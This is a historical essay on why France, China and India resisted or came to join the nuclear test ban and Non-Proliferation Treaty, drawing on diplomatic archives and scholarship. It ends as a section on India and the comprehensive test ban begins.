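The Ministère des Affaires étrangères' *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (1963), sent to every French diplomatic post on 7 October, gave the arguments that diplomats were to use. Like China, the ministry objected that the 1963 test ban treaty left existing weapons alone and allowed underground tests to improve them. It also wrote that the treaty's most obvious effect was to "crystallize" the American and Soviet arsenals at their existing level. These claims are hard to reconcile, because an arsenal that may still grow and improve is not frozen. The ministry made a better point about timing, arguing that the Americans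 and Russians had already tested so much that they could stop atmospheric explosions without endangering their security. France, by contrast, had held fewer than ten tests.

French ministers had taken the same line in private before the 1963 test ban treaty. In July 1961 the foreign minister, Couve de Murville (1961), told his ambassador in Washington that France could not consider ending its tests unless governments also took decisive steps to convert existing stocks to peaceful uses. Neither superpower was likely to meet that condition. France also had a practical reason to refuse the treaty. A note to the published circular records that its Defence Council chose Polynesia for a new test range on 27 July 1962, because the agreements that ended the Algerian war would close the Sahara to French tests. From 1966 France exploded bombs in the atmosphere there, which the treaty would have forbidden.

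In *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, Kennedy asked de Gaulle to keep his position on a test ban open. State Department records show that the letter alluded to possible American nuclear assistance. According to Time, the United States would supply technology that spared France further tests if France accepted some form of shared Western deterrent. De Gaulle was not interested, but this doesn't prove that no concession would have moved him, because this one required him to give up the independence he wanted the bomb for.

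De Gaulle had other motives for wanting a nuclear force. He told a press conference, quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, that France faced possible destruction and could not be certain that its American allies, exposed to death themselves, could protect it. NATO's commander, Lauris Norstad, recalled de Gaulle saying in about 1960 that, since there was no immediate Soviet threat, he had to think first of restoring French morale and not of the security of Europe. Pierre Messmer, de Gaulle's defence minister, confirmed in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that this was the general's opinion. France would probably have built its force under any test ban. Some of de Gaulle's opponents at home accepted his criticism of the treaty but not his conclusion. One deputy conceded in the Assemblée nationale that the treaty somewhat confirmed the superiority of the "two Great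 Powers", but still regretted that France had not signed.

### France's promise to behave as a member

France abstained when the General Assembly voted on the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 June 1968, and its ambassador, Armand Bérard, explained that his government would not sign. In the French view, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was no substitute for disarmament by the countries that had them. But Bérard added that France would behave in future exactly like the states that did join. France was therefore objecting only to the treaty's legitimacy.

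For an exporter, the promise meant giving no help with weapons and making no nuclear sales without safeguards. France gave its most important help to a foreign weapons programme before it made the promise. In 1957 it agreed to build Israel a reactor at Dimona, with an underground plant for separating plutonium, and French companies had completed most of the work by the mid-1960s.

In the 1970s France sold power reactors to South Africa and a research reactor, fuelled with weapons-grade uranium, to Iraq. It also agreed to supply South Korea and Pakistan with reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. All these contracts required safeguards on the French equipment. A treaty member could have signed them lawfully, because the treaty did not require non-member buyers to open the rest of their nuclear industry to inspectors. West Germany, a member, agreed in 1975 to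 sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology.

The United States considered the reprocessing sales dangerous whether or not inspectors visited the plants. South Korea gave up its purchase in early 1976 under American pressure. That December France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants. It stopped work on Pakistan's in 1978, after French engineers had handed over most of the plans. France's 1969 agreement with India is harder to reconcile with its promise of 1968. Under that agreement, France helped India design an experimental breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, which India never placed under safeguards.

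France broadly followed the letter of the treaty without signing it, and from 1976 it went further than the treaty required. It also helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the exporting states that began to agree common rules for nuclear trade in 1975. French policy therefore changed little when President François Mitterrand announced in June 1991 that France would join the treaty. France acceded on 3 August 1992.

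### China's case for more nuclear states

China made no promise like France's. On 13 June 1968, the day after the General Assembly vote, the *People's Daily* published a commentary that called the treaty a "nuclear fraud" by Washington and Moscow. In the English text (Peking Review, 1968), the commentator cited the proverb that magistrates may burn down houses but common people may not even light lamps. He called the pact a "thoroughly unequal treaty", worse than the test ban of 1963.

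Much of his description was right. The treaty left the superpowers' arsenals alone and did not bar them from using nuclear weapons against countries that had none. But he exaggerated its reach, as China had with the test ban, because it bound only the countries that joined. He also left out the position of China itself, a nuclear-weapon state that had exploded a hydrogen bomb a year earlier. The commentary described a two-power monopoly that had been broken "long ago", but did not mention that the new rules would protect the country that broke it.

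In the early 1960s China argued that its own bomb would be good for everyone. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, quotes Zhou Enlai's remark in 1961 that nuclear war would become less likely if all countries had nuclear weapons. In 1963 the government narrowed the claim, saying that whether the weapons helped peace depended on who possessed them, and that as long as the imperialists refused a ban, the world would be more secure if more socialist countries had the bomb. China used much the same reasoning to defend its own bomb in October 1964. Medeiros thinks China made this argument mainly to resist American and Soviet efforts to stop its programme.

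China's conduct after 1964 suggests that he is right. In 1965 the foreign minister, Chen Yi, said that China would help other countries with peaceful nuclear energy but that it was "unrealistic to ask China to help make atomic bombs". China reportedly turned down requests from Egypt in the late 1960s and Libya in 1970. By the early 1970s its leaders were worried that Japan might build a bomb, and in 1973 China signed a protocol to the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America. Within about a year of becoming a nuclear state, China had stopped acting on the idea that more nuclear states were better, though official writers still called the Non-Proliferation Treaty a "conspiracy" in 1978.

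### Exports to Pakistan and others

Pakistan was the main exception. After India's nuclear explosion of 1974, China promised Pakistan support against nuclear threats, and the two governments apparently agreed on weapons cooperation in 1976. Medeiros bases this on American intelligence and on a statement by Pakistan's former leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who mentioned an agreement of June 1976 without naming its subject. The intelligence indicates that in the early 1980s China gave Pakistan a basic bomb design and some highly enriched uranium. One press account traced the design to China's fourth test, in October 1966. In a secret assessment of June 1983, the State Department concluded that China had assisted Pakistan's weapons programme.

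Medeiros identifies motives for China's nuclear help to Pakistan that were more specific than the doctrine of the 1960s, though the help could look like that doctrine in practice. A nuclear-armed Pakistan would balance India, making China less likely to have to choose between fighting India and watching it dominate an ally. Chinese engineers also wanted to learn about Pakistan's centrifuges, which were more advanced than their own equipment for enriching uranium.

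Most of China's other sales in the 1980s had even less to do with breaking a monopoly. It sold uranium products and heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium, to Argentina and South Africa without safeguards. Between 1982 and 1987 it also supplied India with 130 to 250 tonnes of heavy water, probably for reactors that produced plutonium for Indian weapons. China was therefore supplying India while arming Pakistan to balance it. According to Medeiros, the nuclear industry made these exports because it had lost much of its state support and needed foreign currency, and the foreign ministry had little say in what the industry sold.

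### From the IAEA to accession

The first formal change came through trade with the United States. China wanted American reactors, but American officials suspended talks on a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1982 because China would not accept safeguards on its exports. China applied to join the International Atomic Energy Agency the next year and became a member on 1 January 1984. It promised that its exports would be for peaceful purposes and under the agency's safeguards, and that buyers would not pass them on without its consent. That month Premier Zhao Ziyang said in a toast at the White House that China did not "advocate or encourage nuclear proliferation".

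China did not always honour these promises. Soon afterwards, Chinese scientists visited Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. The foreign ministry called it an information-gathering trip. In 1991 American satellites spotted a research reactor that China was building in Algeria without safeguards. China replied that it had signed the contract in February 1983, before it joined the agency, and Algeria then agreed to inspections. It later emerged that China had given an American ambassador a copy of the contract in 1988, but his office had failed to tell the rest of the government.

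China's view of the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself changed more slowly. Zhao still called it discriminatory in 1984. In 1985 China offered to put some of its civil plants under safeguards, which reduced the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states while China gave up almost nothing. China began debating membership internally in about 1987. It sent observers to the treaty's review conference in August 1990, announced in August 1991 that it would join, and acceded on 9 March 1992.

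### Explaining the change

Medeiros credits American policy with a large part in China's change of position. The events of 1982 to 1984 support him, since China gave way on safeguards after Washington had made them a condition of supplying reactors. But American pressure did not get China to sign the treaty in the 1980s. According to Medeiros, Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, was pushing through contested economic reforms and could not risk breaking so openly with Mao's policies. Congress attached conditions to the cooperation agreement in December 1985, and the agreement lay dormant. By the end of the decade China's nuclear industry favoured joining the treaty because membership would help to bring the agreement into use.

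The Chinese officials whom Medeiros interviewed in 2000 and 2001 stressed arms control between the superpowers. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to abolish their intermediate-range missiles, and they were negotiating cuts in long-range ones. China had insisted for years that the superpowers had to act first because vertical proliferation caused horizontal proliferation. By that argument, the superpowers' reductions weakened China's reason for staying out of the treaty, and Medeiros found that the reductions mattered especially to the Chinese military. This is some evidence that the disarmament complaint had been more than a pretext. However, the officials were describing their own government's decision a decade later and had an obvious interest in presenting it as principled.

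China's concern for its image better explains the timing. After the army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, China was looking for ways out of its diplomatic isolation. It announced its decision to join the treaty during a visit by Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, the first leader of a major industrial democracy to come since the killings. Japan provided about 70 per cent of China's development aid. Many developing countries had also been joining the treaty, so China could no longer claim to be refusing on their behalf. Security also mattered. Colonel Zou Yunhua, a Chinese military arms control specialist, wrote in 1990 that the treaty had "quite some defects" but had restrained countries close to building a bomb.

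The chance to join a privileged group cannot by itself explain why China joined the treaty, since China could have done so at any time after 1968. It may have mattered more once France announced that it intended to join, because China would then be the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. Medeiros thinks the French announcement only hastened a decision that China was already close to making, and the dates of China's internal debate support his view.

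Zhang (2015), in *From Opponent to Proponent*, treats the change as a rational evolution and criticizes earlier writers for not tracing its steps. Those steps do suggest calculation, since China stopped recommending the bomb to others after it had its own, and joined the treaty when its existing promises already matched most of what the treaty required. Leveringhaus (who previously published as Nicola Horsburgh), in *Resurgent China and Global Nuclear Politics*, doubts that interest fully explains the change, and argues that China's ideas about nuclear weapons have stayed remarkably constant since 1964 and that it has had to satisfy both the other great powers and the developing countries. This argument explains well why China accepted the rules in practice between 1984 and 1991 while refusing the treaty in principle. It explains less well the exports to Pakistan, which pleased neither audience.

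### The critic as a member

China continued its nuclear exports after joining the treaty in 1992. In 1995 a Chinese state company sold 5,000 custom-made magnets for centrifuges to the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's weapons. China's foreign ministry denied the sale, but officials of its nuclear corporation admitted it. After the United States threatened sanctions, China promised on 11 May 1996 not to assist any nuclear plant outside safeguards. Chinese firms were also reportedly helping to finish the reprocessing plant in Pakistan that France had abandoned.

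At the talks on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, China called for a "fair, reasonable and verifiable" agreement. It wanted an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions and a pledge by the nuclear powers not to use their weapons first. It also wanted limits on demanding inspections on the basis of national intelligence, in which the United States had a great advantage. In June 1996 it gave up its demand for the exemption in return for a possible review after ten years. It won a rule that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection, but did not get the no-first-use pledge.

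China kept testing while it negotiated a comprehensive test ban. It exploded a device on 15 May 1995, four days after the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members had agreed to extend that treaty indefinitely, and held its last test on 29 July 1996. It signed the test ban on 24 September, the day it opened for signature, a month after India had blocked the text in Geneva. France held six final tests between September 1995 and January 1996. The Moscow Times' *France Says Nuclear Tests Will Be Last* reported that France accepted a ban on even the smallest explosions, which the British, Russian and American militaries wanted to keep legal. In 1996 China and France did what they had accused the founders of the first test ban of doing in 1963, which was to give up tests they no longer needed. China, however, had held only 45 tests, the same number as Britain and far fewer than the United States.

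Once inside the treaty, China no longer attacked the division of states into two classes, from which it now benefited, or defended other countries' right to build the bomb. But it kept the demands that applied chiefly to Washington and Moscow. In a statement attached to its accession in 1992, it called on all nuclear-weapon states to renounce first use and on those with weapons abroad to bring them home, as Zhou had proposed in 1963. According to Leveringhaus, it still answers calls to join arms reduction talks by saying that the United States and Russia, with thousands of weapons each, must cut theirs first. These demands would require very little of China, so they are poor evidence of principle, but China had made most of them before it had any privileges to protect.

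France came to defend the established rules and worked for the treaty's indefinite extension. The two former holdouts differed in 2016, when the General Assembly voted to start negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. APLN's *China and the Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (2017) notes that China was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states not to vote against the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry described the talks' purpose as "fundamentally in line" with China's goal of abolition. China then boycotted the negotiations, as the other four did.

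## India's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1965 to 1968

India had campaigned for nuclear arms control for longer than most other critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to nuclear tests in 1954, and his government signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. India also helped to put non-proliferation on the United Nations' agenda. In *NPT@50*, a paper from the New Delhi defence institute IDSA, A. Vinod Kumar recounts that on 10 October 1964, six days before China exploded its first bomb, India's representative in New York asked for a debate on the subject.

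The 1963 treaty had placed few limits on India, since it required no inspections and still allowed underground explosions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would have required India to give up nuclear explosives of every kind and to open its civil nuclear industry to inspection. China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, would keep its weapons whether it joined or not.

### The Geneva committee and its eight non-aligned members

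Governments negotiated most of the treaty in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which first met in Geneva in March 1962. Five of its members came from NATO and five from the Soviet alliance. The other eight, the non-aligned members, were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France never took its seat, and the United Nations yearbook for 1967 lists it as absent.

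The American and Soviet delegates co-chaired the committee, and the treaty advanced when their governments agreed. Shaker (2016), a history by an Egyptian diplomat who sat on the committee, lists separate American and Soviet drafts in August and September 1965, identical drafts in August 1967 and a joint draft on 11 March 1968.

The first American draft barred countries without nuclear weapons from making them, and countries with them from helping anyone else get them. It mentioned reductions in existing arsenals only in the preamble. The eight non-aligned members answered on 15 September 1965 with a joint memorandum, which the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (1965) attached to its report for that summer. They argued that a non-proliferation treaty was only a means to nuclear disarmament, and that it should be "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to halt the arms race and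 eliminate stocks of weapons. The words "or followed by" would have let the nuclear powers sign first and disarm later, but by 1967 India was asking for more than that.

The complaint had support beyond the non-aligned countries. Japan, an American ally, endorsed the memorandum's central demand in October 1965 and wanted nuclear and non-nuclear powers to share the sacrifices equally, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1360th Meeting* (1965). On 19 November the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2028, which set out five principles for the treaty. A delegate had told the First Committee that the principles drew on American, Soviet and non-aligned sources. This probably made them easier to adopt, but it also let each side find its own aims in them.

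The eight found it harder to agree on a common position once the superpowers drew closer. An Indian diplomat's *Note on Meeting of the Non-Aligned Group at the Eighteen Nation Committee* (1967) describes a meeting of their deputy delegates on 10 March 1967. Mexico's delegate, Tello, wanted the group to settle its minimum demands quickly, because he thought nothing could be changed once the United States and the Soviet Union had a joint text. Osman, of the United Arab Republic, refused to let the group draft any common paper at that stage. Tello was somewhat too pessimistic, since the superpowers accepted several amendments in January 1968, most of them about disarmament.

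### The final treaty and the five principles

The first principle of Resolution 2028 was that the treaty should have no loopholes through which any country, with or without the bomb, could "proliferate, directly or indirectly, nuclear weapons". The final treaty leaves at least two. Nuclear-weapon states may still station weapons in allied countries, and they may help each other make weapons, because the treaty bans such help only to non-nuclear-weapon states.

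India also took "proliferate" to cover vertical proliferation, the growth of existing nuclear arsenals. On that reading, the treaty fails the first principle altogether. Most governments thought the word meant the spread of weapons to more countries, and the treaty's preamble refers to preventing the "wider dissemination" of nuclear weapons.

The treaty does worst on the second principle, which called for an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Countries without the bomb accept a permanent ban and inspections. The nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate, and not to share their weapons, which most of them had little wish to do. India told the United Nations that the promise to negotiate was an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it". In the treaty's defence, governments were left to judge what was "acceptable",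 and 95 of them voted to commend the text.

The third principle, that the treaty should be a step towards disarmament, fared better. The non-aligned members deserve much of the credit for Article VI, which contains a promise to negotiate on disarmament, though whether that promise counts as a step depends on what follows it.

The fourth principle called for "acceptable and workable provisions" to make the treaty effective. The treaty has such provisions only for states without nuclear weapons, since nobody checks whether the nuclear-weapon states transfer their weapons or designs to others.

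The fifth principle protected the right of any region to ban nuclear weapons from its territory, which Latin American countries had asked for. Article VII repeats it almost word for word. The drafters had taken the resolution into account, although India could fairly say that the treaty neglected the principle of balance.

### Trivedi's case in Geneva

V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, argued that the superpowers had misunderstood why nuclear weapons spread. He made his fullest statement on 28 September 1967, recorded in the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). "Further proliferation is only the consequence of past and present proliferation", he said, so a treaty that let the nuclear powers keep building nuclear weapons would not stop others for long. As evidence, he cited British and French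 delegates who had warned in the 1950s that more countries would make nuclear weapons unless the existing powers stopped production.

France was an awkward example for Trivedi to cite, because it fulfilled its own prediction in 1960. China is a better one, because Mao decided to build the bomb during a confrontation with a nuclear-armed United States. But even if the United States had stopped producing weapons, it would still have had thousands with which to threaten China, so Trivedi's proposed remedy probably would not have changed Mao's mind.

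That remedy was more modest than India's critics implied. Trivedi wanted Article II to commit every member, nuclear or not, to make no nuclear weapons from then on, though the nuclear powers would keep those they had. On 27 June, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967), he called this "non-armament" rather than disarmament, which means reducing arms. He thought it belonged under the resolution's second principle and reductions under the third. For reductions, he asked only for an article that affirmed the nuclear powers' "solemn resolve" to disarm and was linked to the treaty's review conferences.

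India was therefore proposing a treaty that would have left a few countries with the bomb and the rest without it. Trivedi objected to a rule that bound only the countries without weapons, and he thought a balance of obligations was the only way to solve the problem. He rejected the suggestion that these countries wanted a reward for signing, saying that "nobody wants any compensation".

Trivedi applied the same reasoning to inspection. India was willing to accept controls on plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, since mines and reactors posed no military danger without such plants. It would also accept wider controls if they covered every country. Trivedi said that if any states deserved suspicion, it was those that already had nuclear weapons. He was especially worried that nobody would check whether a nuclear power was helping other countries get them. By his account, China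 thought it desirable for many countries to have nuclear weapons and had said it would not sign any non-proliferation treaty. The lack of checks on nuclear powers was a real gap, but universal inspection would not have closed it in China's case, since inspectors could not have entered a country outside the treaty.

On 25 July Trivedi put the matter more simply by imagining what a government would have to tell its people, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixteenth Meeting* (1967). It would have to say that an aggressive neighbour had developed nuclear weapons and should be left to develop them, and tell them, "You were more advanced than they were, but you have been good." Trivedi said people would never accept that argument. He did not name the neighbour, but the committee would have understood that he meant China.

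Czechoslovakia's delegate, Winkler, had given the opposing case a few minutes earlier. He pointed out that non-nuclear states had started the campaign for a treaty and had themselves proposed different duties for the two groups. He argued that the treaty's limited aim was to stop a danger from growing while governments worked on the larger one. Tying it to other measures would delay it, perhaps for years, he said, and signing it would not mean approving the five arsenals permanently.

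Winkler was right about the urgency, but he gave no reason to expect the nuclear powers to move on to disarmament once they had their treaty. In September Trivedi pointed to a similar promise in the preamble of the 1963 test ban, which had committed its founders to seek an end to all tests. Four years later, he said, that goal was further away than before.

Trivedi also denied that India's objections concealed a wish for the bomb, calling the insinuation "insidious and mischievous". China had exploded its first hydrogen bomb ten days before he spoke in June, but India's policy of not building nuclear weapons had not changed.

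### The search for a guarantee

China's nuclear test in 1964 left India with three broad choices: build a bomb, find a protector or do without either. Two days after the test, President Johnson said that countries without nuclear weapons could count on American support against nuclear blackmail. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri asked for something firmer that December, raising the idea of a nuclear shield for such countries on a visit to London. But India belonged to neither Cold War alliance and did not want to join one, so it needed a joint promise from two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union.

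In April 1967 India sent L. K. Jha, secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, to Moscow, Washington and London to ask for a security assurance. American officials knew the question mattered particularly to India, but they wanted to keep any assurance outside the treaty and base it on the United Nations Charter. India and the other non-aligned countries got only Security Council Resolution 255, which accompanied the treaty in June 1968.

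India had good reasons to find this inadequate. Azim Husain, an Indian ambassador who had also spoken for his government in Geneva, analysed the draft in a top-secret note, *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'* (1968). He objected that the assurance covered only countries that joined the treaty and declared an intention without making a binding commitment. Any permanent member could block action with its veto. The draft also contained no promise to refrain from using nuclear weapons against countries that had none. The three powers could still decide for themselves whether an attack had taken place and what to do about it.

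Husain nevertheless saw "some degree of validity" in the powers' reply that political realities prevented them from promising more. Trivedi had gone further the previous September, saying that assurances "are not the same thing as security". He wanted the nuclear powers to stop adding to the threat before discussing guarantees. His position sounds partly like a response to disappointment, since Indian diplomats had by then spent years asking for a guarantee, but it was also consistent with everything else he said about the treaty.

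### Peaceful explosions and the weapons option

Of the treaty's provisions, the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions affected India's own nuclear programme most directly. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers still hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear charges, and India wanted the right to develop the technique itself. Trivedi asked the committee to delete every reference to peaceful explosive devices from the treaty and objected to a "super-commercial monopoly" in which the nuclear powers would sell explosions as a service. He offered international regulation to prevent anyone from using the research to make weapons, provided that it applied to every country.

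India's proposal was hard to defend because a peaceful nuclear explosive is also a bomb. Winkler told the committee that any country making one was also making a weapon, "whether wittingly or not". Husain agreed in private, writing that India's attempt to distinguish peaceful from military explosions was "scientifically untenable" and that Washington and Moscow regarded a ban on both as basic to the treaty. They were right, because under India's proposal a member could have designed, built and tested a bomb by calling it a peaceful explosive.

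India's interest in peaceful nuclear explosives also came from its debate over nuclear weapons. *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010) traces what Weiss calls a dual-track policy of working towards weapons while campaigning for disarmament. Nehru had said in 1948 that "no pious sentiments" would stop India from using atomic energy for non-peaceful purposes if circumstances compelled it. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded the nuclear programme, told Nehru in 1960 that he could make a bomb in about a year, and Nehru told him to wait for permission. After the Chinese test, Bhabha argued for a nuclear deterrent on the radio. Shastri opposed nuclear weapons but, according to Weiss, accepted Bhabha's compromise of developing a peaceful nuclear explosive.

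India's refusal did not conceal a decision to build an arsenal. In 2016 *The National Interest* reported on a paper from the files of P. N. Haksar, Indira Gandhi's secretary after Jha, that proposed missile-carrying nuclear submarines able to strike deep inside China, and concluded that India had decided by 1968 to go nuclear. In *Waiting for the Bomb*, Joshi (2017) compared the paper with Haksar's known writing and concluded that Haksar almost certainly did not write it. Its contents resemble what right-wing opposition parties were saying at the time.

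Joshi also found that the foreign ministry's leaders had rejected a pro-bomb paper by the diplomat K. R. Narayanan in 1964, and that the atomic energy department was still arguing against a strategic nuclear force in April 1970. At the time of the treaty, the government wanted to keep the option of building a bomb but had not decided to build one. Even the 1974 nuclear explosion did not lead directly to an arsenal.

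### Politics at home

Indian politicians had been arguing about the bomb since the 1962 war with China. The Jana Sangh, a Hindu nationalist party, was the first to demand one, after India's defeat. Parliament debated the party's motion for two days after the Chinese nuclear test. Many in the governing Congress party still opposed nuclear weapons on moral grounds or because of the cost. Signing the treaty would have settled the argument for good. The government could avoid a fight with either side by refusing both to sign the treaty and to build a bomb.

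Indira Gandhi was in a weak position while the treaty was being drafted. She had become prime minister in January 1966, after Shastri's sudden death, and needed Western food and economic aid. That June she devalued the rupee at the insistence of international lenders. Her party condemned the decision, and Joshi writes that she came to believe her advisers had misled her. Congress then lost much of its majority in the election of early 1967. Signing a treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada were pressing on her would have exposed her again to the charge of giving in to foreigners.

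Indira Gandhi cited India's interests as well as principle. Weiss quotes her telling parliament that the refusal rested on "enlightened self-interest" and national security. She also told parliament that India did not propose to manufacture nuclear weapons.

### Husain's note of 11 April 1968

Two top-secret papers, written nine days apart, show how officials discussed the refusal among themselves. Husain's note of 11 April gave advice for the General Assembly's coming debate on the treaty. He listed the four objections India had made in public:

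- The treaty did not stop vertical proliferation.
- It had no purposeful link with nuclear disarmament.
- It would hamper the peaceful use of nuclear energy.
- It imposed inspections only on countries without nuclear weapons.

Husain then examined India's arguments against the treaty and found most of them weaker than his government had claimed. He thought that demanding a halt in the nuclear powers' production meant asking for "a different type of treaty", and that few countries shared India's reading of Resolution 2028. Even Romania and Brazil, the draft's most determined critics, had proposed no amendment on the subject. In his view, India could go on using the argument to justify its decision, but officials should know that "our posture over this is purely tactical".

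He added that American and Soviet diplomats had privately told India that their countries must keep their lead over China for as long as China threatened India and others. If the two powers had accepted the production halt Trivedi demanded, they would have stopped production while China, outside the treaty, continued. The halt, India's main public demand, might therefore have made India less safe from China, the country it feared most.

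Husain considered the American and British offer to open some civil plants to inspection illusory, because a government could hide anything by calling it part of a weapons programme. He advised mentioning inspections only lightly, since pressing the subject would mainly embarrass Moscow, which had made no such offer.

But he didn't dismiss every objection. He thought that disarmament fell within the treaty's scope and that it was "entirely justifiable" to press the nuclear powers to take early steps. He listed proposals that other countries had made or might make, including automatic reviews every five years and a Burmese idea that failure to disarm should be a ground for withdrawal. He wrote that India could not consistently oppose these proposals, and that it should welcome them and say they did not go far enough.

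Husain's advice on China is the most quoted part of the note. He thought India should mention the Chinese threat but avoid making it look like the main reason for refusing. Otherwise the nuclear powers might offer stronger assurances, which would remove the excuse, and public fear might strengthen the demand for an Indian bomb. He may have wanted to conceal that China was the real reason. It is equally possible that he thought India had several reasons and did not want foreign governments to reduce them to one they could bargain over. Either way, he expected India to keep refusing even if it was offered better protection. But his concern about demand for a bomb counts against the view that India's whole public case was meant to keep the way open for weapons, because he was trying to protect the policy of not building them.

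Husain asked the atomic energy department to study how the treaty might be improved in case India had to sign it "at some future uncertain date". He also warned that India should not vote against the Security Council's assurance, since it might one day need whatever help the assurance offered against China.

### Haksar's instructions

A committee of senior officials discussed the note on 18 April. According to IDSA, the committee overruled Husain on vertical proliferation and told the delegation to press the point as before. It also preferred to seek a separate treaty that would allow peaceful explosions under international safeguards. Two days later Haksar sent the prime minister a combined text with his own introduction.

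In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Haksar (1968) began with India's interests and then argued mostly from principle. He recalled that India had refused to sign the 1951 peace treaty with Japan because it was unequal. He wrote that India had for twenty years opposed dividing the world by ideology, alliance or wealth, and that the new treaty added another division. He argued that signing it would help create an impression of progress "where there is none" and that abstaining would "symbolize a protest". He supported this with an estimate that the two superpowers held 320,000 megatons of nuclear explosive in 1963. That was a large exaggeration, since declassified American figures show that the United States' stockpile peaked at about 20,000 megatons.

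Haksar also raised security in the same pages, writing that the absence of two nuclear powers from the treaty might not be decisive, "but for the fact that one of the non-signatories is our neighbor, China". He wrote that the refusal was "not simply a matter of our keeping the so-called options open", which implies that keeping the weapons option open was part of the reason. In his view, India had as much right to nuclear weapons as any other country, but having them was "neither necessary nor desirable".

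His instructions to the delegation were more calculating. The delegation was to avoid polemics against the nuclear powers, neither overplay nor underplay the Chinese threat, and not mention Pakistan. It should lay "special emphasis" on vertical proliferation, the argument that Husain had just called tactical. If other countries proposed better disarmament clauses, India should vote for them but defend its decision not to sign by saying that they did not go far enough, as "it is safe to predict that they will not." It should abstain on the Security Council's assurance and not lead any attempt to delay the treaty, though it could quietly go along with Asian and African countries that tried to.

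Haksar was writing in secret to a prime minister who had already made up her mind, so he had no need to invent principles to persuade her. The first half of the telegram is therefore decent evidence that he believed what he wrote. It isn't conclusive, because the text was also meant for the cabinet, and Haksar said he had added the opening paragraphs to keep the policy consistent with earlier Indian statements. He could have believed the treaty was unjust and still chosen his arguments for effect. Husain and Haksar seem to have differed mainly in how much of the public case each believed.

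### Whether any concession would have won India's signature

By the time of these papers, almost certainly no concession from the nuclear powers would have persuaded India to sign. Before the General Assembly's debate began, Haksar had instructed the delegation to call any improvement in the disarmament clauses insufficient. India had also received something close to what Trivedi requested on disarmament, since Article VI does roughly what his article of "solemn resolve" would have done, and the treaty provides for reviews. Neither softened India's position. Like Haksar's instruction, this suggests that the government was justifying a decision rather than bargaining over it.

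The date of India's decision is less clear. Kumar argues in his IDSA paper that it came before the joint draft of March 1968, and that the government used idealist language to disguise its pursuit of national interest. Husain treats the refusal as settled in his note, but the note dates from a month after the joint draft, so it cannot prove the earlier date. Kumar also thinks India wanted to avoid security guarantees because they would have limited its freedom to build weapons. Husain's warning about China supports this view. However, Husain also suggested asking for a more explicit promise through diplomatic channels, "if we are at all interested", which sounds more like lost hope of getting such a promise than fear of getting it.

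Weiss thinks India's position probably hardened when it learned of the treaty's cut-off date, which put China among the nuclear-weapon states and left India out. The date did give Indians a specific inequality to resent, but neither Husain nor Haksar mentions it. The American draft of 1965 had already reserved nuclear status for countries that had weapons by a date to be filled in, and India, which had no bomb, would have missed any date the drafters were likely to choose.

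The historian Jayita Sarkar, in *The Making of a Non-Aligned Nuclear Power* (2015), calls India's course between 1964 and 1968 a "proliferation drift", a gradual movement towards a weapons option without a single deciding moment. This fits the archives that Joshi studied better than the idea that India was concealing a plan to build a bomb. The political scientist Andrew Kennedy, in *India's Nuclear Odyssey* (2011), argues that the drift was slow because India felt it had some implicit protection against China from both superpowers, which made a bomb less urgent even though India had failed to get a formal guarantee. If he is right, India could refuse the treaty without losing much security, because its refusal was unlikely to make either superpower stand aside if China attacked.

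A larger offer might have persuaded India to sign between 1965 and early 1967, before positions hardened. It would have had to include a halt in production by all the nuclear powers, a joint guarantee from Washington and Moscow, and some way for India to keep its research on peaceful explosions. India would have found a production halt particularly hard to refuse, since it had been asking for one since the 1950s. But China would not have joined, and the superpowers would not stop production while China continued. They also could not allow peaceful explosions without defeating the purpose of the treaty. Husain recognized this limit, writing that if the government ever changed its mind, it could hope to improve the clauses on disarmament and peaceful uses, but not the basic prohibitions in Articles I and II.

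## India's refusal of the comprehensive test ban, 1995 to 1996

On 11 May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed, without a vote, to extend it indefinitely. An Indonesian proposal would have renewed the treaty for 25 years at a time, and Mexico wanted stronger recommendations on disarmament to accompany permanent extension. But by 5 May a majority of the members, 103 states, had endorsed indefinite extension.

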